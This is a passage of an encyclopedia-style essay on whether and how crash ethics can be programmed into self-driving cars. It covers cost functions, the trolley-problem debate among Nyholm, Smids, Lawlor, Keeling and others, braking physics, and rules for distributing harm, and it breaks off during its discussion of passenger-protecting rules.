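# Can ethics be programmed into self-driving cars? The debate over moral algorithms for crashes and risk

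## What it means to program a car for a crash

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver for all or part of a journey. It is heavy and moves fast among people, so it will sometimes hit something, and its programming then affects who gets hurt. Swerving may spare the passengers but endanger a cyclist, while staying in the lane may do the opposite. Since the early 2010s, philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued about whether manufacturers should program a moral rule for such moments into the car, what that rule should be, and who should choose it. In this debate, an *accident algorithm* is the part of the software, explicit or implicit, that determines how the car behaves when a collision is likely or unavoidable. A *harm-distribution rule* is a principle for distributing harm, or the risk of it, among the people a manoeuvre affects.

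Driverless cars already carry the public, mostly as taxis in American cities. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, served 14 cities after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By late October it also had riders in Las Vegas and was preparing to launch in Madrid and in Toronto, where it hopes to carry its first passengers in 2028. According to Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025), it provided more than 14 million trips that year and expected to reach a million a week by the end of 2026.

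### The truck and the pedestrian

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a case that makes much of the argument easier to follow. A self-driving car is carrying five passengers when a heavy truck coming the other way suddenly leaves its lane and heads straight for them. In a split second, the car's sensors register the truck's path and likely weight, and the software calculates that a collision will kill all five unless the car swerves towards the pavement on its right, where an elderly pedestrian is walking. If the car swerves and hits him, he will die, and the five will probably live. None of the passengers could take the controls in time.

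Should the car swerve to save the greater number, or run into the truck to protect a man who has nothing to do with the emergency? Somebody has to set the car's priorities beforehand, and Nyholm and Smids use the case to ask more generally whether the passengers' safety always comes first or whether fairness or the overall good can sometimes outrank it.

This is a *dilemma case*, a traffic situation in which every available manoeuvre is likely to harm someone seriously. It is simplified so that we know who will die on each path and there are no options in between, such as braking hard and taking a glancing blow. A real car would have to work out the possible manoeuvres and their outcomes from imperfect data.

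### How the software perceives, predicts and plans

Driving software continuously identifies what is around the car, estimates what those things will do next, and picks a path.

Perception turns readings from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. This list contains much less detail than a person sees through a windscreen. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrate this by setting a photograph of a street with parked cars beside a laser scanner's rendering of a driving scene. They add that software still misclassifies some objects and may miss details, such as a person's posture, that would affect an injury. In the truck case, the planning software might receive only the information that an object is probably a pedestrian, without the fact that the person is elderly.

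Prediction is harder because it concerns intentions. The transport researcher Noah Goodall gives the example of a person at the kerb who may be about to step out or may just be standing there. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) also describes the "flying pass", in which a driver races towards a queue of stopped cars and slips into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the manoeuvre looks identical to the start of a rear-end crash. A car that took evasive action every time would be dangerous, so the software has to work with probabilities, since the other driver will most likely turn off but might not.

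Planning is the job of the *motion planner*, which compares possible paths and selects one. It usually does so with a *cost function*, a formula that scores each path by adding up weighted penalties, and it takes the path with the lowest total. Gerdes and Thornton start from a simple example with no ethics in it:

$$J = C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left|\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)\right|$$

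Here $e(i)$ is the predicted gap between the car's path and the desired path at moment $i$, and $\delta$ is the steering angle. The engineer sets the weights $C_1$ and $C_2$. A large $C_2$ makes the car steer gently and allows some drift, while a small one makes it follow the desired path closely, even if that takes abrupt steering. The ratio of the weights depends on how the engineer wants the car to drive, since physics does not fix it.

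A cost function for crashes has the same form with graver entries. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, proposes what he calls a primitive version:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

$X$ is the set of possible outcomes if the car takes a given path, $P(x \mid X)$ is the probability of each outcome $x$ on that path, and $s(x)$ is its severity. The path's *risk*, in the usual sense, is the sum of probability times severity over all possible outcomes.

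If we apply this formula to the truck case and count each death as 1, staying in lane scores 5 and swerving scores 1, so the car swerves. If the truck is a little slower and each passenger has only a 15 per cent chance of dying, staying in lane scores 0.75 and the car holds its course. The car swerves only if each passenger's chance of death exceeds one in five, so a modest error in the estimate could decide whether the pedestrian lives. Goodall considers the probabilities the most technically complex part of the formula and the severities the most morally difficult, since someone has to put death, injury and vehicle damage on one scale.

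### Three places for a moral rule

Engineers can program a harm-distribution rule as an explicit instruction. They might specify that the car must never mount a pavement where someone is walking, or that it must always accept property damage to avoid injury. Under the pavement rule, the car would hit the truck head-on even if swerving had a lower expected harm. Outsiders can easily read and dispute such an instruction.

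It can also be a weight in the cost function, which is much less conspicuous. If harm to the pedestrian counts the same as harm to a passenger, the cost function favors swerving by five to one in the original truck case. To reverse that, an engineer would have to count the pedestrian's death as more than five times as bad as a passenger's. A weight can also produce behavior that its author never considered and that no explicit rule calls for. Gerdes and Thornton point out that a car with a heavy weight on occupant safety might give pedestrians little protection, because hitting a pedestrian generally hurts the occupants less than hitting another vehicle.

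The software can also learn its rule from data. Goodall cites an early Carnegie Mellon vehicle, ALVINN, whose neural network (a program that adjusts itself to fit examples) learned to steer from two minutes of human driving. Engineers could train a network on recordings of crashes and near-crashes in the same way. But people in danger often save themselves even when doing so harms a stranger, and a network trained on their behaviour will do the same. Goodall also worries that manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour their own customers. A preference for the occupants could go unnoticed in a complicated network until someone analysed long-term crash trends.

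A car may still follow a rule even if nobody has written one down. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* borrows the term "implicit ethical agents" for cars whose makers aim only at avoiding crashes. The term describes machines whose design steers them away from bad outcomes without any representation of ethics. When every path is likely to end in casualties, such a car has no basis for ranking the alternatives, but it will still end up on one of those paths.

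### Why Goodall and Lin think crashes need programming

Goodall and the philosopher Patrick Lin developed an argument around that last observation in the mid-2010s, and most later work starts from their argument.

Goodall reports that a passenger car travelling at 100 km/h needs about three seconds to stop, and a loaded tractor-trailer about eight. To be completely safe, a car would have to predict with certainty what everyone nearby would do during that time, and it can't. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a situation in which every possible movement leads to a crash. Good software can make such states rarer, but it cannot rule them out on a road with other people on it. Goodall gives the example of a flawless car waiting at a red light, boxed in on all sides, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind, a situation that better sensors would not help it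 escape.

Removing human drivers would not solve the problem either. Goodall cites figures showing that 256,000 crashes in the United States in 2000 involved wildlife, 73,000 involved pedestrians and 51,000 involved cyclists. He also estimates that replacing 90 per cent of the country's vehicles would take 30 years, even if every new one were fully automated.

A car facing a crash usually has no time to hand control to a human. American highway designers allow a driver 200 to 400 metres to notice and react to something unusual at 100 km/h, which Goodall converts to 7 to 14 seconds. In one study of partly automated cars on an empty test track, a quarter of the people were reading while the car drove. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, cites simulator experiments in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain a grasp of the situation after activities like reading or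 napping. A typical accident allows only one or two seconds, so even a small fraction of 40 seconds is too long. Handing over control is hardly an option in a driverless taxi, since the passenger may be in the back seat and may not know how to drive.

That leaves the software to determine what the car does. Lin argues that simply braking doesn't avoid the moral question, because braking can also hurt people. On a wet road, or with a truck close behind, slamming on the brakes can be the worst option. Cars will therefore need what he calls crash-optimisation, which means choosing the course likely to do the least harm, as well as crash-avoidance.

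In Goodall's example, a self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but harms only its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, with moderate harm to both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works if the bus driver corrects in time but otherwise causes the most dangerous kind of collision with the bus. The car's path will depend on logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier.

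In Lin's view, this timing changes how we should judge the result. A driver who panics and swerves the wrong way has an excuse that the programmer and the company lack, because they make their decision with no emergency under way. Nyholm and Smids conclude that leaving the car without a definite response means knowingly giving up a responsibility to control what happens in traffic, so in their view that choice needs defending too.

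The physical part of this argument seems very hard to dispute, and the handover part has grown stronger now that companies run cars without a driver. The final step is more doubtful. It shows that manufacturers are responsible for whatever default they ship, but not that the default must rank people or count potential victims. A company could decide that its cars will brake as hard as possible and stay in lane in every emergency, concede that this will sometimes go badly, and defend the policy as simple and predictable. Goodall proposes something similar for when his rules conflict or don't cover a situation: the car should "brake and evade". Lin would answer that "it works out best on average" is already a moral position. He is right, but it is a much more modest position than a table of whom to hit.

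Goodall also considers the objection that dilemma cases are too rare to matter. He replies that a car makes ethical choices whenever it shifts risk from one person to another, as when it crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room. This is true, and it is an important reason to care about the ethics of ordinary driving, but it doesn't show how often a car will face a dilemma like the one with the truck and the pedestrian.

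Goodall says perhaps the strongest objection to working on crash ethics is that, if automation saves lives, delaying it for this work will lead to more deaths. He answers that a fall in total deaths could still be unacceptable if, say, more cyclists died, and that carmakers need the public's trust to succeed. He also called the safety benefits speculative, which was fair in 2014 but is much harder to maintain after Waymo logged 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

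### The trolley cases and three ways of reasoning

The truck case resembles two well-known thought experiments in moral philosophy about a runaway trolley, or tram. In the *switch* case, the trolley is heading for five people stuck on the track, and you can pull a switch to divert it to a side track, where it would kill one person. Most people think you may pull the switch. In the *footbridge* case, you are on a bridge over the track next to a very large man, whose body would stop the trolley if you pushed him off. Most people think it would be wrong to push him, although here too one person would die and five would live.

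Strictly speaking, the *trolley problem* is the question of why killing one person to save five seems permissible in some cases but not in others. Nyholm and Smids trace this use to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In casual use, the phrase often means just the cases themselves.

Lin adapts the switch case to cars. You are driving in manual mode and, through malice or inattention, are about to run over five pedestrians. The car's crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves, killing one other pedestrian. By intervening, the manufacturer has killed someone, whereas it would arguably only have let five people die at your hands if the system had done nothing. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, and Lin expects the law to agree, so the manufacturer has a reason to hesitate even though intervening saves four lives on balance. Nyholm and Smids think the comparison with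 trolley cases is misleading, mainly because designers plan in advance, under uncertainty, and with legal responsibilities that the trolley stories leave out.

Three styles of moral reasoning recur in the debate, and they can give different answers in the truck case. *Utilitarian* reasoning holds that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome for everyone overall, on some measure such as lives saved. On this view, the car should swerve. *Deontological* reasoning holds that some duties and prohibitions bind us even when breaking them would produce a better total. On this view, it might be wrong to steer into a man whom the truck never threatened. *Contractarian* reasoning looks for the rule that everyone affected would have reason to accept, given their own interests. Most of us are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. We might agree to swerving because we are more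 likely to be among the five than to be the one, or we might insist that pavements stay safe for people who took no part in the risk. Contractarian reasoning settles the case less quickly than the other two, and its answer depends a good deal on what each person knows when the bargaining starts.

### The Maurer volume

An early open-access book brought these disciplines together. It was edited by the engineers Markus Maurer, Chris Gerdes and Hermann Winner and the transport geographer Barbara Lenz, with funding from the Daimler and Benz Foundation, and appeared in German as *Autonomes Fahren* (2015) and in English as *Autonomous Driving* (2016). The English edition has 32 chapters on topics ranging from machine perception to city planning and liability questions relevant to insurance, with only a small part on ethics. The project behind the book ran from October 2012 to September 2014 and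 included workshops where the contributing engineers and lawyers had to agree on what "autonomous" meant.

The volume takes no single position on crash ethics, and Maurer's own claim is fairly limited. Following a later interpreter of Kant, he defines autonomy as self-determination under a higher moral law. For a car, he says, humans lay down that law when they program its behaviour, and the car must then act consistently with it. Maurer reports that this definition led his engineering students to see that building such a car means implementing moral laws as well as developing technology. Experts from other fields were divided, and some rejected the definition outright. He asks how a car should behave when at least one road user will inevitably be injured, but he proposes no rule of his own for distributing harm and refers the reader to the chapters by Lin and Gerdes.

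Lin makes the case for crash-optimisation and also gives the book's most uncomfortable example, a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. He can see why some people would spare the girl, but notes that the code of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, rules out discrimination by age. He also doubts that German law would let a company sell a car capable of making the choice, because the country's constitution puts human dignity first. Yet he finds tossing a coin troubling too, and says he is raising questions and has no definitive answers. He asks the industry to explain its reasoning to the public before the crashes happen.

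On the engineering side, Gerdes and Thornton argue that the philosophers' categories translate directly into control theory. Utilitarian aims become costs for the planner to minimize, and deontological rules become constraints that it may not violate while any permitted path remains. They also doubt that a car will know enough to calculate who would be hurt and how badly, and suggest that it may be more reasonable to concentrate on avoiding the collision.

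## Is a programmed crash a trolley problem?

By 2016, newspapers and researchers were comparing crash programming with the trolley cases. Lin wrote that the thought experiment might now happen in the real world. The behavioural scientists Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan saw a "striking resemblance" between the two. They proposed to survey people's intuitions about crashes with the methods psychologists used on trolley cases, and to start the moral discussion from the results. If the comparison holds, philosophers have already done much of the work on the ethics of crash programming, since they have been writing about trolley cases since the 1960s. Nyholm and Smids tested the comparison and found that it fails in three respects.

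Programmed crashes differ from trolley cases in who decides and when, whether responsibility counts, and whether the outcomes are certain. Because of these differences, Nyholm and Smids consider the trolley literature "not the best, nor perhaps even a particularly good, place to turn" for guidance. They reject only the strong analogy between the two, and still hold that manufacturers must program cars for crashes.

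### Who decides, and when

Nyholm and Smids think that people decide how a self-driving car will respond to an emergency long before it happens, a point Lin also stressed. They therefore disagree with describing the car as making split-second decisions about life and death, as Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen described driverless systems in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. A human driver who suddenly has to choose between one pedestrian and five is much closer to the bystander at the switch than any programmer is.

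Nyholm and Smids also expect citizens, lawyers, ethicists, engineers, risk experts and manufacturers to negotiate the plan, and these people may consider anything they think relevant. The bystander in the trolley problem decides alone and can consider little more than the five people on one track and the one on the other. Nyholm and Smids compare the bystander's situation to a trial in which the jury may hear only a tiny part of the evidence.

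The timing may make a moral difference because, as an anonymous reviewer suggested, different principles may suit the two situations. Keeping expected deaths low looks reasonable as a policy for a whole fleet, even if we would hesitate to judge a panicking driver by it. If that is right, programming a car to swerve in the truck case is easier to defend than a driver's decision to swerve.

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, disputes the claim that trolley cases allow only a few considerations. Each case is limited in this way, but philosophers keep inventing new ones to add what the old ones left out. Anyone who thinks that age or consent matters can write two cases that differ only in that respect. People mock this practice as "trolleyology", a term Lawlor gladly adopts.

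He is right about the method, but his reply doesn't address how many parties have a say in the decision. No variant of the switch case shows how a regulator, a carmaker and a cyclists' association should settle a disagreement. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* makes this point in its summary of work by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which holds that trolley cases treat design as a purely moral problem and ignore the need for political agreement on the law. Still, negotiators need reasons to prefer one rule to another, and a well-chosen case can supply them.

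### Responsibility

The philosopher Allen Wood thinks trolley cases leave out facts that would be decisive in real life. Public agencies or regulated companies run trolleys, and they normally keep bystanders away from the switches. Someone who meddled with a switch would be criminally responsible for any death that followed. In Wood's view, these omissions make the cases useless for real-world ethics.

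Nyholm and Smids think he goes too far, because an unrealistic example can still serve a theoretical purpose. They claim that nobody who programs a real car can set responsibility aside. They distinguish forward-looking responsibility, a duty to shape what will happen, from backward-looking responsibility, which means answering for what has happened. Both matter to the choice of an accident algorithm. If a self-driving car and an ordinary car collide and people in both are badly hurt, there will be a lawsuit, and decent people will also ask themselves whether it was their fault.

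Lawlor accepts that responsibility matters and uses it in a trolley-style argument. Seven adults are waiting to cross a road in Britain, where cars keep left. One runs safely past the near lane. Five follow too slowly and end up in front of a car that can't stop in time. The seventh thinks crossing looks unsafe and stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person who waited.

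Lawlor compares this case with a trolley problem that has three tracks, with five people on the track ahead and one on each side track. Someone who would divert the trolley has no reason to prefer right to left. On the road, however, swerving onto the pavement seems clearly worse than swerving the other way. The numbers are the same in both cases, so something else must explain why one swerve seems worse.

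One possible explanation is blame, since the person who waited was careful and the others took a chance. Lawlor gives blame some weight but doesn't want to rely on it, because software can hardly tell a reckless adult from someone blown into the road by a gust of wind. He prefers a simpler explanation, that people on pavements are entitled to be safe from cars, and he later extends it into a general rule against swerving into danger. This works well as a reply to Nyholm and Smids. Because the trolley case leaves out the rules of the road, comparing it with a car crash shows how much those rules matter to us.

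### What the car cannot know about the truck

The philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson complains that moral theory mostly ignores risk, and cites the trolley problem, with its guaranteed outcomes, as one example. Nyholm and Smids apply this complaint to their case of the truck and the pedestrian, and describe what the car's software would have to estimate.

- **The truck.** Its path, its weight and its speed at impact all affect whether the passengers die. The software may recognise the model and have its empty weight on file without any information about the load. The truck driver might steer back into her lane, or brake half a second before the crash and take much of the force out of it.
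- **The road.** A slippery surface limits how hard the car can brake, and even very good sensors give only an estimate of the surface.
- **The passengers.** Their chances in a head-on collision depend on their age and health, on whether they are wearing seat belts, and on whether they are drunk.
- **The pedestrian.** Face recognition might give a fair idea of his age but not of how robust he is. Death rates for pedestrians describe a whole population and may predict little about one elderly man. He might also step out of the way, and the estimate of that may have to come from simulations.

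Many people would refuse to swerve if doing so were certain to kill the pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids suspect that many would consider it right to swerve and save the five if his chance of dying were 10 per cent, or only 1 per cent. Standard trolley cases don't involve such probabilities, a difference that Nyholm and Smids call categorical. Reasoning about risk concerns harms that may never happen, and it raises its own puzzles, such as why it can be wrong to expose someone to a danger that never materialises.

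Lawlor answers by adding probabilities to the scenario. In his version, staying in lane carries a 90 per cent chance of a collision, in which each of the five passengers has a 40 per cent chance of dying. Swerving carries a 10 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, who has a 10 per cent chance of dying if hit. The pedestrian's overall chance of death if the car swerves is therefore 1 per cent.

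Lawlor then compares this with a surgeon who could save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy young man without his consent, with the same 1 per cent chance of killing him. Most of us would forbid this, and medical law does. Lawlor concludes that 1 per cent is far from negligible and that the car should stay in its lane, unless somebody can explain why driving is different from medicine.

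So a trolley-style case can contain risk, and Nyholm and Smids are right only about the standard cases. Lawlor's verdict is much harder to accept. On his figures, staying in lane leads to 1.8 expected deaths and swerving to 0.01. Over a hundred such emergencies, staying in lane would kill about 180 passengers to spare one pedestrian. One could also answer his challenge by distinguishing drivers from surgeons. Every car that passes a pedestrian imposes a small risk without the pedestrian's consent, and we accept this because we all use the roads, but we have no comparable arrangement with surgeons.

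### Experiments and idealisations

These replies reflect a disagreement about what a thought experiment is for. The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller compare thought experiments in applied ethics to models in the social sciences, which are useful only if they keep the variables that matter. By that standard, the switch case is a very poor model of a car crash.

Lawlor thinks the comparison is wrong and that trolley cases are more like laboratory experiments. An experimenter tries to hold everything constant except one factor, and the laboratory doesn't have to resemble the world outside. In the same way, a philosopher finds two similar cases that people judge differently, proposes a principle to explain the difference, then tests the principle against new cases and revises it. The method depends on differences between cases, so a list of differences is no objection to it.

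Lawlor overreaches when he adds that only the critics treat trolley cases as models. His own paper opens by observing that most authors who bring trolleys into the discussion of cars seem to expect the right answer in the switch case to settle much of the question about cars, which is to use the case as a model. Nyholm and Smids were attacking a view that people really held, even if careful trolleyologists never did.

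Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, had already defended trolley cases on somewhat different grounds. He responds to what he calls the "Moral Difference Argument", which holds that the cases are irrelevant because they differ from real collisions in morally important ways. He replies that dilemma cases are idealisations, which remove complications so that we can see how one moral consideration bears on another. A principle we find that way can still apply when the complications return. If the cases persuade us that intending a death is worse than foreseeing one, a car's uncertain estimate of a truck's weight gives us more to consider but no reason to drop that belief.

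This seems right as far as it goes, but the difficulty comes when we put the complications back. A physicist who works out how a block slides down a frictionless slope can then add a term for friction, but ethics has no agreed way to account for risk. If it is wrong to kill an innocent pedestrian to save five people, is it also wrong to give him a 1 per cent chance of death, or one in a million? A ban on imposing any risk would forbid driving, so the principle must allow some risk, and we can't work out how much from the idealised case. Nyholm and Smids's point about probability still holds in this form.

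### What Foot, Thomson and Kamm offer

The early papers on the trolley problem contain ideas that apply fairly directly to cars. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley case in 1967, discussed it alongside two medical cases. In the first, a doctor can give a scarce drug either to one patient who needs a huge dose or to five who each need much less. Most of us think the doctor may save the five. In the second, the doctor could save five people by killing a healthy patient and giving them his organs, which almost everyone thinks is monstrous.

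Foot explained the contrast by separating negative duties not to harm people from positive duties to help them. The doctor with the drug has positive duties to all six patients and can't fulfil them all. The doctor who takes the organs violates a negative duty to fulfil positive ones, and negative duties are usually stricter.

In the truck case, the danger to the five passengers comes from the truck. Swerving would mean killing the pedestrian to rescue them, which breaks a negative duty to him. If the self-driving car is instead heading towards five pedestrians and can only steer towards one, it will kill somebody on either path, so two negative duties conflict. Foot thought that the driver of a runaway tram could steer towards the smaller number in such a conflict. A car whose cost function only counts deaths would swerve in both cases, because each weighs five deaths against one, but Foot's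 distinction gives a reason to treat them differently.

The distinction is a little blurred, since the car is also carrying its passengers towards the truck. But anyone who wants the program to account for more than the number of deaths would have to take a position on that distinction.

Judith Jarvis Thomson put more weight on what people can claim from one another, so that one person may have a stronger claim than another against having a threat turned towards them. Philosophers working on crash algorithms have since used both ideas to separate people involved in a traffic emergency from those who aren't. Someone in another car has joined the traffic and its risks, whereas someone drinking coffee outside a café has not. The distinction is plausible in extreme cases like these, but less clear for a cyclist in the next lane or a pedestrian waiting at the kerb.

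Frances Kamm states the trolley problem more broadly than Thomson does. As Nyholm and Smids report, she asks why certain people, using certain methods, may kill a smaller number to save a larger one, when other people using other methods may not. Anyone who concludes from the usual verdict on the switch case that cars should always spare the larger number misuses the problem, because they ignore who is acting and how. Applied to cars, Kamm's question is whether a company may kill a stranger, by steering a customer's car into him, to save the people inside. This is very close to the question about responsibility that Nyholm and Smids say the trolley literature leaves out.

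### Can we trust our verdicts on cases?

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption, shared by everyone defending trolley cases so far, that our reactions to them tell us something about morality. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene found that most people object to pushing the large man off the footbridge, but a majority accept using a switch to drop him onto the track through a trapdoor. It is hard to see how the trapdoor could make a moral difference.

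Philosophers have also spent more than half a century looking for a principle that fits all the usual verdicts, without agreeing on one. Shelly Kagan suspects that any principle that did fit would be messy and full of distinctions that strike us as irrelevant.

If our reactions to trolley cases are this erratic, our reactions to car crashes are probably no better. The cases are similar, and crashes are harder to judge because they involve probabilities and other road users who respond to the car. On this view, we should learn from the trolley literature to give little weight to our reactions to individual crashes, including those that the Moral Machine survey collected from millions of people. We should start instead from more general judgements, such as that killing is worse than injuring, or that people in cars shouldn't shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians.

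This is a serious problem for Lawlor, whose method begins with people's different reactions to a pair of cases. His argument about the pavement can still hold, however. Kamm relies on cases as much as any philosopher does, and even she requires a principle to express some plausible value on its own. The principle that trapdoors are better than pushing fails this test. The principle that people on the pavement should be safe from cars passes it easily, though few of us needed a thought experiment to believe it.

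The general judgements have a weakness too, because they conflict. In the truck case, one favours fewer deaths and another favours leaving the pedestrian alone, and neither settles which should take priority. It seems wiser to give verdicts on cases less weight than to reject them, and to trust them most when we can say which features of the case led us to them.

### The "not going to happen" objection

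Another objection is that self-driving cars will never face such dilemmas. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said that in millions of automated miles the company had never had to pick "between the baby stroller or the grandmother", according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* (2016). Ten years later David Twohig, a former Waymo engineer, went further and called the trolley problem a myth, arguing that a self-driving car could not, in theory, get into a situation where it can't prevent the accident. The French motoring site Caradisiac, which reported his claim in August 2026 in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, added a sceptical "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

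The doubt is justified, as Goodall's boxed-in car at the red light shows. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, doesn't expect to prevent every death. In an exchange in Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), she says that the company talks about "when" its cars will be in fatal crashes, never "whether", and that it plans for them. As Streetsblog USA understands it, the plan is to take vehicles off the road for retesting, so it concerns what happens after a crash. Defant's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (2026), which generally favors the machines, begins its account of their failures with a Waymo car that struck a child in January 2026.

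Chatham's claim is more modest and more believable. A crash can be unavoidable without giving the car a choice of victims. But his evidence is weaker than it looks, because a car with no rule for ranking victims would not record a dilemma. Its logs would show only a crash or a near miss, and engineers would have to reconstruct the other available paths to discover that the car had a choice.

Himmelreich gave the objection a theoretical basis in 2018. In a dilemma case, the car must be moving too fast to stop but still have enough control to choose whom it hits. A slow car can brake, and a fast one can't steer precisely, so he thinks the cases are close to contradictory.

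Some rough physics helps here. A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which braking and turning have to share:

$$a_{\text{brake}}^2 + a_{\text{turn}}^2 \le (\mu g)^2$$

Here $a_{\text{brake}}$ and $a_{\text{turn}}$ are the car's deceleration and its sideways acceleration, $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. On dry tarmac $\mu$ might be 0.8, which gives a limit $a$ of about 7.8 m/s². If the car uses all its grip for one purpose, the distance it needs to stop from speed $v$, and the distance it travels while moving sideways by $w$, are roughly

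$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad d_{\text{swerve}} = v\sqrt{\frac{2w}{a}}$$

At 30 km/h the car stops in about 4 metres, while changing lanes (a shift of 3.5 metres) takes about 8. At 100 km/h it needs 49 metres to stop but only 26 to change lanes. These figures ignore reaction time and the need to straighten up afterwards, but they suggest that if an obstacle appears 35 metres ahead at motorway speed, the car cannot stop but may still be able to swerve. Dilemma cases are therefore physically possible, but only within a fairly narrow range of distances and with the car at the limit of its control.

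In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues that a car in this position should not swerve. She concludes from the dynamics of braking and tyre grip that, given how little information the car will have, braking in a straight line is always the least risky option. By the same rough figures, a car that brakes in a straight line from 100 km/h reaches the obstacle 35 metres away at about 54 km/h. A car that uses all its grip to swerve is still travelling at nearly 100 km/h when it reaches whoever is in the other lane, and it may be skidding.

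Davnall's argument is the best reason to think that engineers can often do without a table of victims, but the word "always" is harder to accept. In the truck case, much of the danger comes from the truck's own speed, which the car's brakes don't reduce. If the pavement is wide and the pedestrian is far to one side, swerving could well be safer for everyone. Lin's point about braking also applies, since this policy leaves the harm with whoever is in the car's path and, when the obstacle is heavy, with the car's passengers.

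Keeling rejects what he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument" for the same reason that he rejects the argument from moral differences. If a dilemma case is an idealisation, its value doesn't depend on how often cars face one, just as frictionless slopes can teach us mechanics even though none exist. This is a good defence of using dilemma cases to find principles, but it doesn't show that a company should spend its engineers' time programming for them. For that, we would need to know how often a car has both a real choice and enough information to make it. Himmelreich would rather philosophers looked at everyday driving.

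### Useful directly or indirectly

In 2023, Nyholm viewed the comparison more favorably than he had before, concluding that it is useful either directly or indirectly. Foot's distinction between harming and failing to help is a good candidate for direct use, since a programmer could in principle write it into a planner as a constraint.

Nyholm and Smids's 2016 paper may be the best example of using the trolley problem indirectly. They compared it with programmed crashes and asked where the analogy fails, which is the method Lawlor accuses them of misunderstanding. The comparison led them to issues that an ethics of crashes has to deal with, including negotiation among many parties, planning for emergencies in advance, responsibility before and after the event, and decisions under risk.

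## Which rule should share out the harm?

Adding probabilities to the truck case makes it a better test of rules for distributing harm. Suppose the software estimates that if the car stays in its lane, each of the five passengers has a 0.6 chance of dying and the pedestrian is safe. If the car swerves, each passenger's chance of dying falls to 0.1 and the pedestrian's rises to 0.8. With these invented numbers, the main rules lead to different choices.

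| Rule | What it compares | Stay | Swerve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | Everyone's risks, added up | 3.0 | 1.3 | Swerve |
| Protect the passengers | Each passenger's risk | 0.6 | 0.1 | Swerve |
| Help the worst-off person | The highest risk anyone faces | 0.6 | 0.8 | Stay |
| Never swerve into others | The risk to the bystander | 0 | 0.8 | Stay |

Staying in lane gives 3.0 expected deaths (five times 0.6), and swerving gives 1.3 (five times 0.1, plus 0.8). Minimising deaths and protecting passengers favour the same manoeuvre here only because the car has several people in it. With one passenger, staying would cause 0.6 expected deaths and swerving 0.9, so a car that minimised deaths would stay in lane, while one that protected its passenger would still swerve.

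### Minimising expected deaths

A *harm-minimising car* keeps expected deaths or injuries as low as possible, whoever suffers them. Several authors call it "utilitarian". The best argument for it appeals to self-interest as well as to the general good. If you were equally likely to be any of the six people in the truck case, your chance of dying would be 50 per cent if the car stayed in lane (3.0 expected deaths divided by 6) and about 22 per cent if it swerved. You would want it to swerve, and so would the other five if they didn't know which person they would be either. The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with this kind of reasoning in the 1950s.

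The argument is less persuasive to people who know whether they are more likely to be pedestrians or passengers. Someone who can't afford a car and walks to work will be a pedestrian far more often than a passenger, and this rule puts the people in a full car ahead of one person on foot.

Adding up harms can also mislead when they differ greatly in size. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or set off a rockslide that will destroy a thousand people's parked cars. The driver should obviously set off the rockslide, even though enough wrecked cars might add up to more harm than one damaged arm. Kauppinen would therefore count a harm only if it is serious enough to compare with the gravest harm at stake. He suggests sorting injuries into perhaps five classes, from death down to damage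 to replaceable property. The car would deal with the classes in order, and consider disabilities only once the risk of killing someone was negligible.

Lin's helmet case is harder to resolve. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. She is more likely to survive, so a harm-minimising car steers into her. She becomes the target because she took a recommended safety precaution. Lin also worries that riders who learn how cars choose might stop wearing helmets. That effect would probably be small, because a helmet helps in every other kind of crash and few riders will ever be in this one. But targeting her is unfair however rarely it happens. A manufacturer could make the software ignore helmets, which would cause some extra deaths, but anyone who accepts those deaths has admitted that something besides the amount of harm matters.

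### Protecting the passengers

A *passenger-protecting car* puts its own occupants' safety first. On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), the philosopher John Danaher called this kind of rule a "Randian algorithm", after the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended selfishness. Mercedes-Benz came close to endorsing such a rule in 2016. *Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019) quotes Christoph von Hugo, the company's manager of driver-assistance systems and active safety, as advising, "Save the one in the car." Within days, the *Daily Mail* ran a headline saying that Mercedes cars would run over a child rather than risk injuring the people inside.

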